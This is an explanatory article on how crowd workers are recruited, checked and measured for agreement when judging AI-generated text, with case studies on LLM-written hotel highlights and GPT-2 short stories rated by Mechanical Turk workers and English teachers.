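# Failed attention checks and low agreement in crowdsourced judgements of AI-generated text

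## How people are paid to judge AI text, and how agreement is measured

In human evaluation of AI-generated text, people read what a language model has written and judge it. They may give it a score, answer yes or no, or choose the better of two texts, which researchers call a preference judgement. Older automatic scores mostly count the words that a text shares with a reference text, and they work poorly on long, open-ended writing. Researchers have therefore treated human judgement as the standard against which other evaluation methods are measured.

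Crowd workers do much of the judging. They sign up on an online platform, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, and earn a fee for each task. Students, the researchers themselves and expert annotators (judges with training or experience relevant to the text, such as teachers or scientists) do the rest. The exact shares are hard to determine. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 computational-linguistics papers that used human judges on longer texts and found that 65% gave no information about a recruitment platform.

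The simplest use of the judgements is to compare systems. If people prefer system A's text to system B's in 60 of 100 pairs, A has a win rate of 60%. Papers and public leaderboards can rank systems by win rate. Companies also train models on the judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer first trains a reward model to predict which output people would choose, then trains the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

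Researchers also use human judgements to test LLM judges, which are large language models (LLMs) that rate or compare texts in place of people. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three undergraduates each labelled 3,600 model answers. The researchers used the majority label when the three disagreed, then checked whether an LLM judge gave the same verdicts. In all these uses, an error in the human labels affects the result, whether that is the ranking, the chatbot or the assessment of the LLM judge.

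### A task from start to finish

*I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of persuasion, used a common type of task. Each page showed the worker a post stating an opinion, a comment by a person and a comment by GPT-3.5-turbo. The worker marked whether they agreed with each text, then chose the comment more likely to change the poster's view. The researchers randomised the order of the comments so that a habit of picking the first one would not favour either the person or the model. They also included two simple attention checks, which are items with a known right answer that test whether the worker is reading, and excluded workers who failed.

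Researchers first decide who may take part. Platforms record how often researchers have approved a worker's past submissions, and a study can set a minimum approval rate. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, required a rate above 99%, at least 200 completed studies and English as a first language. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) required only 80% but recruited from a pool that Prolific calls "AI taskers", who have experience of testing and evaluating models. Some researchers add a qualification task, which workers must pass before they see the main task. One experiment in *Hey, guess what* (2026), a study of what people infer from a remark, admitted only workers who had passed a pre-test on implied meaning.

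Workers who are admitted give their consent, read the instructions and sometimes practise. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026), workers did four practice trials on unrelated material. Each then judged 200 items, some written by people and some by LLMs, in four blocks of 50 with short rests in between.

The pay is modest. Prolific requires at least £6 an hour, recommends £9 or more, and calculates the rate from the median completion time. *Is That Clear?* paid £3 for a task with a median of 17 minutes, or about £10.60 an hour, and promised a £0.20 bonus for careful answers. Because the fee is fixed, workers who hurry earn more per hour, but approval rates, checks and bonuses give them reasons to take care.

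After collecting the answers, researchers exclude workers who failed the attention checks, but their rules vary a good deal. *Corpus Prevalence* dropped people who missed at least four of eight checks (nine of 115 recruits), while *Human-AI Complementarity* dropped anyone who missed one of three (four of 424). Excluded workers may still be paid. In one experiment for *Hey, guess what*, nine people failed the checks, but the platform had already approved eight of their submissions because it was set to approve normal-looking ones automatically.

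The last step is to combine the judgements, since several people usually judge each item. Mei and colleagues found that three was the most common number of annotators. Researchers can average scores, and they usually settle choices by majority vote. Among the roughly 30% of papers that described any step for resolving disagreements, 38% used a majority vote and 24% averaged. With three voters and two options, a majority vote always produces a winner, even if all three voters guessed. The final labels therefore don't show whether the voters were unanimous or split, so readers need a separate measure of agreement.

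### Kinds of check

The simplest attention check tells people which answer to give. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) gives the example of a survey question about favourite colours that instructs people to select both red and green, regardless of preference. In *HireWatch* (2026), a study of how job-interview questions are chosen, workers had to pick 25 questions from a bank of 200 items. The instruction was hidden in item 101, which read, "This item is not an interview question. Please include it in your selections." Someone skimming for phrases that sound like an interview would miss it. A similar check uses a nonsensical statement that any attentive person should disagree with, such as a claim to swim across the Atlantic to work every day.

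Other checks use the task itself. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), people rated how well pairs of words matched, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each list of about 100 analogies included five plainly bad ones, such as "dog is to puppy as happy is to sad". A rating above 4 on one of these counted as a failure. With longer texts, a researcher can plant an obvious error in a summary and see who reports it. Only 24% of the crowd workers in *Real-World Summarization* (2025) passed such a check. To catch a planted error, a worker has to do some of the actual task, which takes more than following a one-line instruction.

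A comprehension question tests whether someone has understood the instructions or the background material. Some *HireWatch* participants read a company memo and were then asked which areas it required interviewers to evaluate; 120 of 150 answered correctly. The researchers kept the other 30 in the analysis, then repeated it without them to see whether the result held.

Minimum completion times catch people who finish too fast to have read anything. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) committed in advance to excluding any submission completed in under four minutes. No submissions were that fast, though four people failed a separate check on the quality of their responses. According to Prolific's *Methodological justification pack*, the platform also flags submissions completed much faster than the median.

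The type of check also affects who gets paid. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* lets researchers refuse payment only when workers fail checks that use instructed answers or nonsensical statements, and in studies of five minutes or longer a worker must fail at least two. Researchers cannot refuse payment over failed comprehension questions. They must let workers reread the material and try twice, and workers who fail both attempts withdraw from the study. Prolific does not list a planted error in a summary as either type of check, so a researcher who relies on one can discard the ratings but cannot withhold payment under this policy.

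With any kind of check, a careless worker may pass by luck and a careful one may fail by mistake. Many studies of generated text do not use checks, or at least do not report them. Mei and colleagues found a data-filtering step, such as an attention check, in only 6% of papers.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Inter-annotator agreement is how often different people give the same judgement of the same item. The simplest measure of it is a proportion:

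percent agreement = items with matching judgements / all items judged

Raters who don't read the texts still agree some of the time. If two raters each toss a coin to choose between two texts, they will match on about half the pairs. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) explains how kappa corrects for this. It estimates how much agreement chance alone would produce, then divides the raters' agreement above that level by the maximum possible above it.

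kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. In Cohen's kappa, the version for two raters, chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each category. It is calculated by multiplying the share of items one rater put in a category by the share the other rater put there, then adding up the products for all categories.

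Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of texts, A and B. They make the same choice on 63 pairs, and each picks A about half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for A plus 0.5 × 0.5 for B, or 0.50.

kappa = (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.26

Agreement of 63% is about a quarter of the way from chance (50%) to perfect agreement. Two raters judging 100 pairs would reach it if they shared a view on 26 and guessed on the other 74, since guessing would add about 37 matches.

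The second example concerns verdicts of right or wrong. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists read individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of scientific papers and mark each as correct or not. Suppose that two raters do this for 100 criticisms, that each calls 90 of them correct, and that they agree on 84. These (invented) totals fix all four cells of the table:

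| | Rater 2: correct | Rater 2: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: correct | 82 | 8 |
| Rater 1: incorrect | 8 | 2 |

Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1, which comes to 0.82.

kappa = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

These raters agree far more often than the pair who compared texts, yet their kappa is less than half as high. The bottom row of the table shows that rater 1 called ten criticisms incorrect, and rater 2 agreed about only two of them. If each rater had picked ten criticisms at random, they would have matched on one on average. Nearly all of the 84% agreement comes from both raters saying "correct" most of the time, and two people who said "correct" nine times in ten without reading would agree almost as often.

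Researchers sometimes call this a paradox, because both raters may well be right about most of the items. Artstein and Poesio defend the low figure. They argue that reliability implies an ability to tell the categories apart, and that when one category is very common, the only real test is whether raters agree on the rare one. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives an extreme example from a set of biology texts, where about 200 of more than 19,000 words and symbols belonged to passages that rename a gene. If two annotators each marked 200 words and symbols with no overlap, they would still agree on about 98% of the data. The practical meaning of a low kappa depends on the question. The ratings in the table might be good enough to show that most of the criticisms are sound, but they are nearly useless for finding the unsound ones.

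### More raters, and scales

For three or more raters, Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula but measures agreement as the share of rater pairs that agree. If three people judge an item and split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the item's observed agreement is 0.33. Chance agreement is calculated from all the raters' pooled judgements.

Kappa in these forms counts every disagreement as equally bad. That suits a choice between two texts, but on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 is a much smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha allows for the difference, and it also copes with missing ratings and any number of raters:

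alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical scores, the disagreement between two ratings is usually the square of their difference. Observed disagreement is the average over pairs of ratings of the same item, and expected disagreement is the average over all pairs of ratings in the data, regardless of item. Suppose two raters give four summaries scores of 4 and 5, 2 and 2, 5 and 4, and 1 and 2. The observed disagreement is 0.75 and the expected disagreement is 4.82, so alpha is 0.84. If every mismatch counted the same, alpha would be 0.09, because the raters gave identical scores only once. A reported alpha therefore means little unless the researchers also say how they measured disagreement between ratings.

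Researchers have no agreed threshold for a good agreement value. Computational linguists mostly follow a convention from content analysis, in which values above 0.8 are reliable and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. On a looser scale from medicine, anything from 0.2 to 0.4 is "fair", which includes the 0.26 from the first example. For comparison, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, had academics and students record how 41 papers described their annotators, a fairly factual task. The readers matched on 79.2% of entries, with an average alpha of 0.585.

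### Reliability and validity

All of these coefficients measure reliability, which is whether other raters working independently from the same instructions would give the same judgements. They don't measure validity, which is whether the judgements are about the right thing. People asked which of two stories is longer will agree almost perfectly, but their answers don't show which story is better. Artstein and Poesio compare raters to witnesses who agree on something false because they share a prejudice. A likely example comes from the evaluation of generated text. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) cites research in which Mechanical Turk workers tended to judge a text by its form more than its content. Such workers could agree that a fluent, inaccurate summary was the better one.

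The two aims can also conflict. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) point out in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that a mechanical rule, such as counting a keyword, is easy to repeat but tends to lose the concept the researcher cared about. A more holistic judgement keeps the concept but leaves more room for readers to disagree.

Raters may disagree because they are inattentive or lack the skill that the judgement needs. The question may also be unclear. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a review of 478 questions that researchers had put to judges of generated text. More than half did not define the quality being judged, and "fluency" covered 15 different criteria. Careful, competent readers can also differ in taste or priorities, even when the instructions are clear. An agreement coefficient combines all these causes in one number, and as Mei and colleagues note, it cannot distinguish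 a subjective task from badly written instructions.

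## Hotel summaries: three quarters of annotators failed the checks

Several of these causes appeared together in *Real-World Summarization*. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, researchers at Charles University in Prague and the travel company trivago, paid crowd workers to find mistakes in "highlights", short summaries that an LLM writes from a hotel's description to help travellers choose. The researchers wanted to know how often a highlight contained a claim that the description didn't support.

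Most workers failed the attention checks, but the share differs between versions of the paper. The July 2025 preprint of *Real-World Summarization* reports a pass rate of 24%, so about three quarters failed. The version published that November reports 33%, so two thirds failed. The researchers do not explain the change. The published version's figures are better to use because it also gives results for each check.

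### Marking errors in a highlight

The researchers recruited 124 native English speakers from the UK and US through Prolific, all with approval rates above 90%. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, had written the 496 highlights. For each one, a worker read the hotel's description, then dragged the cursor over the smallest part of the highlight that would need to change to correct an error. The worker also chose one of three labels:

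- Non-checkable: the description doesn't mention the information. One example called a hotel pet-friendly when the description never mentioned pets.
- Misleading: the highlight takes a fact out of context, such as advertising a pool when the hotel has a pool table.
- Incorrect: the highlight contradicts the description or contains a severe mistake, such as placing Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport near a hotel in Istanbul.

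The worker ticked a box if the highlight had no errors. Promotional phrases such as "a local gem" did not count as errors.

Each worker judged eight ordinary highlights and two attention checks, which produced 992 ordinary judgements, two per highlight. The researchers ran three pilots to test the instructions and the time needed, and they ran separate campaigns for longer and shorter descriptions. They encouraged workers to search the text with Ctrl+F. Everyone earned £8 an hour, and workers who passed both checks earned a bonus of £4.60 an hour. The whole exercise, including the pilots, cost nearly £800.

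One check paired the description of a hotel in Dubai with a highlight that included "wonderful views across the Hudson River to New Jersey". The other was a highlight that the researchers had carefully examined and found free of errors, so workers had to leave it unmarked. The first check catches careless workers who always tick the "no errors" box, and the second catches those who mark a few words every time.

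On the Hudson River highlight, 76% of workers marked an error, but only 39% labelled it as incorrect. On the clean highlight, 51% correctly marked nothing.

The wrong labels are hard to interpret. The description doesn't mention the Hudson River, so a worker could reasonably call the claim non-checkable, but the instructions explained "incorrect" with the very similar Schiphol example. A worker who chose the wrong label had probably not absorbed the instructions, but had still noticed that something was wrong.

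The researchers don't say whether a wrong label counted as a failure. If any mark on the Hudson River highlight was enough to pass, the percentages imply that 43% of workers marked errors in both highlights and 18% marked none in either. In that case, marking too many errors was more common than marking too few.

### Why two checks fail more people than one

The pass rate for several checks together can look alarmingly low even when the pass rate for each check is moderate. For example, if 49% of workers pass each of two checks, and passing one makes a worker no more likely to pass the other, then 24% (0.49 × 0.49) pass both. That happens to match the preprint's figure.

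The actual checks differed in difficulty and were not independent. If passing the Hudson River check meant marking any error in that highlight, and the checks were independent, 0.76 × 0.51, or 39%, of workers would have passed both. Only 33% did, probably because workers who are quick to mark errors do well on the Hudson River highlight and badly on the clean one.

Extra checks also remove careful people. Someone with a 95% chance of passing each check has a 90% chance of passing two and an 86% chance of passing three. If the researcher allows one miss in three, that person's chance of being kept rises to 99%. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many checks each person took and how many they were allowed to miss.

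### What the workers' marks were worth

The workers' marks suggested that 58% of the highlights were free of errors. The researchers then asked experts within the company to examine 60 of the marks, 20 for each label, and the experts found no error in 32. Of the rest, 13 were unlikely to cause complaints, 13 might cause complaints without a demand for compensation, and two were serious. Because the sample had equal numbers of each label, it doesn't give an exact rate for all the marks. Still, reporting that 42% of highlights contained errors would probably have made the problem look worse than it was.

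The researchers divided the workers into two groups, A and B, and each highlight was judged by one worker from each group. Group A found 288 highlights free of errors and group B found 287, but the groups often marked different things. The researchers measured their agreement with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of one group's marks that match the other group's, and recall is the share of the other group's marks that the first group found.

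F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0, when no marks match, to 1, when they match perfectly. It was 0.34 for longer descriptions (precision 0.307, recall 0.382) and 0.28 for shorter ones. These scores count any overlap between two marks as a match, even if their labels differ. When the labels also had to match, F1 fell to about 0.20 for longer descriptions and 0.11 for shorter ones.

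Some of this disagreement comes from the method. As the researchers point out, people who choose where a highlight starts and ends can differ in more ways than people who choose between categories. But highlights are only about a sentence long, and any overlap counts as a match under the looser score, so differences over boundaries can't explain most of the disagreement.

Excluding the workers who failed would have left too little data. If failures were spread at random, about 45% of the highlights would have had no judgements left and only 11% would still have had two. The researchers couldn't annotate enough highlights themselves, so they kept everyone's judgements and used them to assess three LLM judges.

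Two of the models, Gemma3 and o3-mini, passed the planted check, so a pass doesn't prove that a person did the reading. The researchers contrast this with the 33% of workers who passed, but that figure covers both checks, and 76% of workers had noticed a problem with the Hudson River. o3-mini was still not a useful judge, since it marked errors in only four of the 496 highlights. A planted error has to be blatant to be fair, so catching one is weak evidence that a judge can find subtle errors.

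GPT-4o had the opposite fault. It reported errors in all but 21 highlights, often for nonsensical reasons. The researchers' scores for shorter descriptions don't quite support their conclusion that no model matched the human groups as well as the groups matched each other. Human agreement was so low that a model that objected to nearly everything could equal it. GPT-4o's F1 against group B was 0.29, slightly above the 0.28 between the two human groups, and on the stricter measure it scored 0.15 against group A, compared with 0.11 between the groups.

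### Did long descriptions cause the false marks?

The researchers suspected that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in a long description marked it as an error. This is plausible because a worker has to read the whole description to be sure that a highlight is unsupported, and someone in a hurry may stop before finding the sentence that supports it.

A discrepancy between the preprint and the published version of *Real-World Summarization* weakens the evidence for this. In the preprint, group B had the longer descriptions and made more false marks, which fits the explanation well. In the published version, both groups judged highlights from longer and shorter descriptions, and only the wording of the "no errors" box differed. Group A's box read "I did not find any errors in this summary", while group B's read "There were no errors in this summary". If the published account is right,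 length can't explain why group B made more false marks.

The wording of Group B's box may have led cautious workers to mark something, because they had to vouch for the highlight itself. But the researchers found no significant difference that they could attribute to the wording. The bonus may have had a similar effect in both groups, since workers who expect planted errors have a reason to look for them everywhere.

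The agreement scores also leave it unclear whether length made the marks less reliable. The groups agreed more on longer descriptions, which seems to be evidence against this, but if a fact is hard to find, two workers may both wrongly report it as missing, and their false marks will match. A better test would pair the same highlight with a short and a long version of the description and compare the false marks. Reading times would also help to distinguish workers who searched and failed from those who didn't search.

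In an earlier, simpler campaign, 30 people judged each of 120 highlights. They chose between no error, unsupported information, a contradiction, or both kinds of error, and didn't have to locate the errors. Each person had one attention check, a highlight with a very prominent unsupported claim. Removing everyone who failed it eliminated between 27% and 37% of the judgements for each highlight, leaving 19 to 22.

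That is close to the 24% of workers who missed the blatant Hudson River error in the later campaign, even though the later task was harder. The later campaign's failure rate was much higher in large part because of the clean highlight, a check the simpler campaign didn't have. Some of the people who passed the simpler campaign's checks may also have been too ready to see errors.

The simpler campaign still produced more useful data, because the researchers could use the share of people who reported an error instead of relying on two opinions. People tended to agree on blatant errors and split on subtle ones. More people reported errors in highlights that shared fewer words with the description (a correlation with a magnitude of 0.63). In the later campaign, the same measure had a correlation of only 0.17 with whether workers marked any error. Part of the drop occurred because two workers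 can produce only three results (neither, one or both marked an error). A different model had also written the highlights.

### Failure rates in other studies

An earlier study also found a high failure rate. For *RoFT*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2020) paid 200 Mechanical Turk workers to read passages that began with human writing and continued with text from a model. The workers saw one sentence at a time and had to say where the model's text began. Some passages contained an instruction to choose "human-written" at every step, and about 25% of the workers failed to follow it.

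Removing those workers barely changed the agreement. Pairs of workers chose the same sentence 18.3% of the time before the exclusions and 18.6% afterwards. The task was difficult even for attentive workers. Those who passed the checks found the exact boundary in only 15.8% of their attempts.

More recent studies mostly report lower failure rates. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people compared literary styles in five real trials and two check trials. In *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025), a study of automated responses to stereotypes, participants read conversations and answered questions about their topics. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants talked to an AI, some after a warning about persuasion. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues asked people with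 experience of an occupation to rate LLM answers to tasks from that job.

| Study | Platform | Reason for exclusion | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dugan and colleagues | Mechanical Turk | Ignored an instructed answer | About 25% |
| *The human-authorship halo* | Prolific | Failed two check trials | 3.8% |
| *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* | Prolific | Failed an attention question or at least two topic questions | 2.0% |
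| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | Prolific, specialist pool | Failed one of three checks | 0.9% |
| Mertens and colleagues | Prolific | Failed more than one of four checks | 11.6% |
| *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* | CloudResearch Connect | Failed attention or bot checks | 13.2% and 9.3% in two experiments |

Compared with these figures, a failure rate of 67% or 76% is far from typical. The hotel checks were also harder than most, because workers had to do the main task correctly to pass them.

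Low failure rates on simple checks don't guarantee good data, though. Mertens and colleagues discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, although only 11.6% of participants had failed the attention checks. They also rejected people who gave nearly the same rating to every answer, contradicted themselves, spent very little time on the pages or gave implausible estimates of how long a task would take.

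*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) excluded an even larger share of participants without using attention checks as a filter. Participants edited AI-written summaries, a task meant to take 30 minutes. Of the 64 people who finished, 53% were excluded: 18 who took less than five minutes and another 16 who made no changes to the first summary. The second exclusion assumes that the first summary always needed editing so, like the clean hotel highlight, it depends on the researchers being right about the text.

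Studies of human-written text can also lose many annotators. In *Whose Assessment of Distress*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) had people judge the emotional distress in Reddit posts. During screening, the researchers watched for people selecting and copying the text, a possible sign of using a chatbot, and flagged 38% of those who started.

All these figures come from researchers who reported their exclusions. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 papers in which people looked for unsupported claims in generated text, and found that they often lacked details about quality assurance. Failure rates in unreported cases could be higher or lower.

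### Are crowd workers unsuited to the task?

In the preprint, the hotel researchers concluded that crowd workers are not suitable for tasks with longer inputs and potentially subjective judgements. They softened this in the published version, suggesting that for difficult tasks it may be more cost-effective to have larger groups judge fewer texts, or to keep a list of trusted workers who have passed several qualification tests.

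Larger groups would help only if researchers compared the share of workers who marked an error in each highlight, instead of taking a majority vote. The 992 judgements could have provided 20 each for about 50 highlights. But 49% of workers marked an error in the clean highlight, so a majority vote of 20 similar workers would be close to a coin toss. On average, about 15 of 20 would mark the Hudson River highlight and about 10 would mark the clean one, which is enough to rank the Hudson River highlight as more suspect.

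A smaller sample gives a less precise estimate of how common errors are. If 42% of the sampled highlights contain errors, the margin of sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way with 496 highlights and about 14 points with 50. The smaller sample could still give the more accurate estimate, because adding highlights does not correct for workers who see errors that aren't there.

Researchers can also train annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a large collection of preference judgements for which the researchers worked with a vendor and made 9.4% of the training tasks attention tests. A batch could move on to the main collection only after annotators had passed at least 85% of its tests. The researchers mainly gave people extra guidance, but they also removed more than 350 who repeatedly failed quality or performance checks. The annotators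 of the hotel summaries had instructions with examples but no qualification task, so their results are weak evidence of what a trained or more carefully selected group could do.

The case against crowd workers also lacks a comparison with experts. The company's experts only reviewed marks that workers had already made, so they could identify false alarms but not errors that everyone had missed. Two experts might also disagree about whether an attraction 10 km away is "close", and nobody knows what F1 they would have reached. To separate poor work from an ambiguous task, the researchers would have needed a few experts to mark the same highlights independently, with the same instructions and two checks.

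## Short stories: Mechanical Turk workers compared with English teachers

Unlike the hotel study, *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared crowd workers with experts. Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers rated the same 400 stories, half written by people and half generated by GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

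GPT-2's stories often left their subject within a few sentences, so careful readers should have rated most of them lower than the human-written stories. The scores therefore test how carefully the raters read, which makes the experiment useful even though it is dated and Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026.

To copy a common design, the researchers surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 in which Mechanical Turk workers had judged generated stories, puns, metaphors and similar texts. More than half used a five-point scale, and the papers usually had three raters per text. Thirty-two didn't report what qualifications the workers needed, and 35 didn't report how much they were paid. All the texts were in English, but only 11 papers mentioned a language test or a restriction to English-speaking countries.

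### Four scores per story

Each story answered a writing prompt from Reddit. In one prompt, ten legendary dentists review every toothpaste, and nine of them are hunting the tenth. The researchers picked 200 prompts, each with a story by a Reddit user. They trained GPT-2 further on stories from the same collection, then had it write a story for each prompt. They cut every story to 150 words or fewer so that length would not distinguish the human stories from GPT-2's.

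Raters scored each story from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest) on four scales:

- Grammar: how grammatically correct the text is.
- Coherence: how well the sentences fit together.
- Relevance: how closely the story follows the prompt.
- Likability: how enjoyable it is.

Three workers scored each story. They earned $0.20 for a task with one story, or $0.35 for a task that paired a human story with a generated one. Each worker could take part in only one version of the experiment but could rate any number of stories within it. The standard version was open to workers from five English-speaking countries who had approval rates above 90% and at least 1,000 approved tasks.

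### Apart and side by side

The researchers collected scores for the human stories on three different days, each time from new workers. A separate group rated only GPT-2's stories, and another rated both kinds side by side. The average scores were as follows.

| Raters | Stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, day 1 | Human | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
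| Workers, day 2 | Human | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Workers, day 3 | Human | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Workers | GPT-2 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, side by side | Human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers, side by side | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers | Human | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers | GPT-2 | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

When workers saw either only human-written stories or only GPT-2's, the two kinds got similar scores. The researchers concluded that workers fail to distinguish them, which is slightly too strong. The human-written stories scored significantly higher on at least one scale on each of the three days, but which scales depended on the day the task was run: coherence and relevance on day 1, relevance and likability on day 2, and coherence alone on day 3.

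Agreement was just as unstable. For grammar, alpha was 0.21 on day 1, −0.03 on day 2 and 0.18 on day 3. On day 2 it was close to zero on all four scales. The day 2 workers had met every entry requirement, but they agreed less with one another than a group admitted with no requirements (0.08 for grammar). Without the repeat runs, the requirements would have seemed to work, because adding the restriction to English-speaking countries had raised alpha for grammar from 0.05 to 0.21.

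Restricting the task to workers in English-speaking countries did affect the scores. Workers from countries where English is not the main language rated the human stories significantly lower for grammar, coherence and relevance than workers in English-speaking countries rated GPT-2's. They gave the human stories only 3.45 for coherence. A researcher who compared these two sets of ratings would have concluded that GPT-2 wrote better than people, when the main difference was who did the rating.

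When raters saw the stories side by side, they scored GPT-2's clearly below the human-written ones on every scale except grammar, where GPT-2 was competent. The researchers attribute this to calibration, since people who read one rambling story after another may become generous, and seeing a better story alongside reminds them what deserves a high score. Consistent with this, GPT-2's relevance score fell from 3.44 to 2.70. Having the same person rate both stories also keeps a rater's strictness from being mistaken for a difference in writing quality, because a strict rater marks both down.

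Agreement on individual stories stayed poor even then, with no alpha above 0.20.

### Thirteen seconds a story

Because agreement was low, the researchers checked how long workers spent on each story. Mechanical Turk reported a working time for every task, but many workers accepted several tasks at once, so the time reported for one task included time spent on others. The researchers instead measured the time between consecutive submissions. One worker's reported average was 360 seconds per story, but the actual average was 22 seconds and the median was 13. Finishing a 130-word story in 13 seconds would require reading 600 words a minute, with no time left for the prompt or the four scores.

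The researchers then removed everyone whose median time was below 40 seconds, which they considered a low bar. This removed 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. On day 2, the remaining workers' average rating for the coherence of human stories was 4.33, up from 3.92. Their average for grammar also rose, while their averages for relevance and likability hardly changed.

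The corrected times can understate how long a worker spent on a story. Someone who carefully rates five stories in five browser tabs and then submits them all together will seem to have spent a few seconds on four of them. The researchers believe such workers were mostly waiting before they submitted, but timestamps can't confirm it. Long gaps also inflate the averages. Even after the correction, the workers on day 1 averaged 135 seconds per human story, nearly twice the teachers' 70 seconds. A median is less affected by these gaps, but 42% is still an estimate of the share of ratings that came from people who didn't read properly.

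Workers paid per item earn more per hour by working faster. A worker would have earned about $10 an hour at the teachers' pace and about $55 an hour at 13 seconds a story. But the teachers also received a fixed fee, so piece rates can't fully explain the workers' haste.

A few people did most of the rating. The majority of workers rated only one or two stories, while a handful rated more than half of the stories in an experiment, and those who took several tasks at once were often among the busiest. Such an uneven split was normal on Mechanical Turk. Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, found that workers with fewer than 1,000 completed tasks made up 72.4% of the workforce but did only 12.3% of the tasks. Even with three raters per story, the same hurried person can therefore be one of the three on most stories. One or two such people could account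 for much of the variation between days. Their repeated ratings also undermine the significance tests, which treat the 600 scores on each scale as independent.

Requiring a high approval rate did not reliably keep careless workers out. The researchers tried a much stricter rule, with a 99% approval rate and at least 10,000 approved tasks, but the 40-second limit still removed 35% of the ratings. They blame requesters, the people who post tasks, for approving nearly everything, and cite an estimate that 95% of workers had an approval rate of 98% or more.

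Requesters have good reason to approve poor work, because rejecting careless submissions may also drive away careful workers. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) found that workers worry about their approval rates, because many requesters filter by them, and that they avoid requesters who often reject work.

*A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi, 2021) describes other requesters who rejected work in bulk when they didn't get the results they expected, which lowered the scores of good and bad workers alike. Sometimes the problem was low pay or incomplete instructions. Krista Pawloski, who started on the platform in 2008, recalls in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race* (2026) that requesters could refuse payment with no repercussions, and that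 workers could spend hours fighting them. Approving everything and rejecting whole batches both make the approval rate a poor guide to who reads the text.

### Three English teachers

Karpinska and colleagues recruited three teachers through personal contacts. All had a qualification in teaching English as a second language, and each earned $125. They used the same interface as the workers. They rated the 200 human-written stories first and GPT-2's stories a week later, without being told that a machine had written the second set.

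The teachers scored the human stories higher by 0.65 points for coherence, 1.28 for relevance and 0.73 for likability. Like the workers, they saw no real difference in grammar.

The researchers write that the teachers scored GPT-2's stories 3.73 for coherence and the workers scored them 4.11, but 4.11 is the workers' day 1 score for the human stories. The correct figure is 3.82, so the two groups rated the coherence of GPT-2's stories almost the same. They differed far more on relevance, which the teachers scored at 2.54 and the workers at 3.44.

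The design also favoured the teachers, who rated both kinds of story, while each group of workers in the separate tasks rated only one. The fairer comparison is with the workers who saw the stories side by side. Their gaps were 0.44, 0.79 and 0.49, roughly two thirds of the teachers' gap on each scale. Much of the teachers' apparent expertise may therefore come from having the same people judge both kinds of text. But the teachers, of whom there were only three, still showed larger gaps despite rating the two sets a week apart.

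The teachers always rated the human stories first, so part of the gap may also come from their becoming stricter over time. This is unlikely to explain most of it, since workers who saw the stories side by side also rated the human ones higher.

The teachers slowed down when the writing got worse, averaging 70 seconds per human-written story and 87 per generated one, while the workers sped up, from an average of 135 seconds to 92. The teachers thought a person had written the stories and tried to work out what the author meant, which made coherence hard to score. They found relevance easiest because many of the stories had clearly drifted from the prompt. All three teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to get used to the scale, and most workers never rated that many.

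### A clear difference despite low agreement

The teachers often disagreed about individual stories.

| Teachers' alpha | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human stories | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| GPT-2 stories | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.54 | −0.07 |

Apart from the 0.54, these agreement values are no better than the workers' on day 1. Despite agreeing so little, the raters still clearly separated the two kinds of story.

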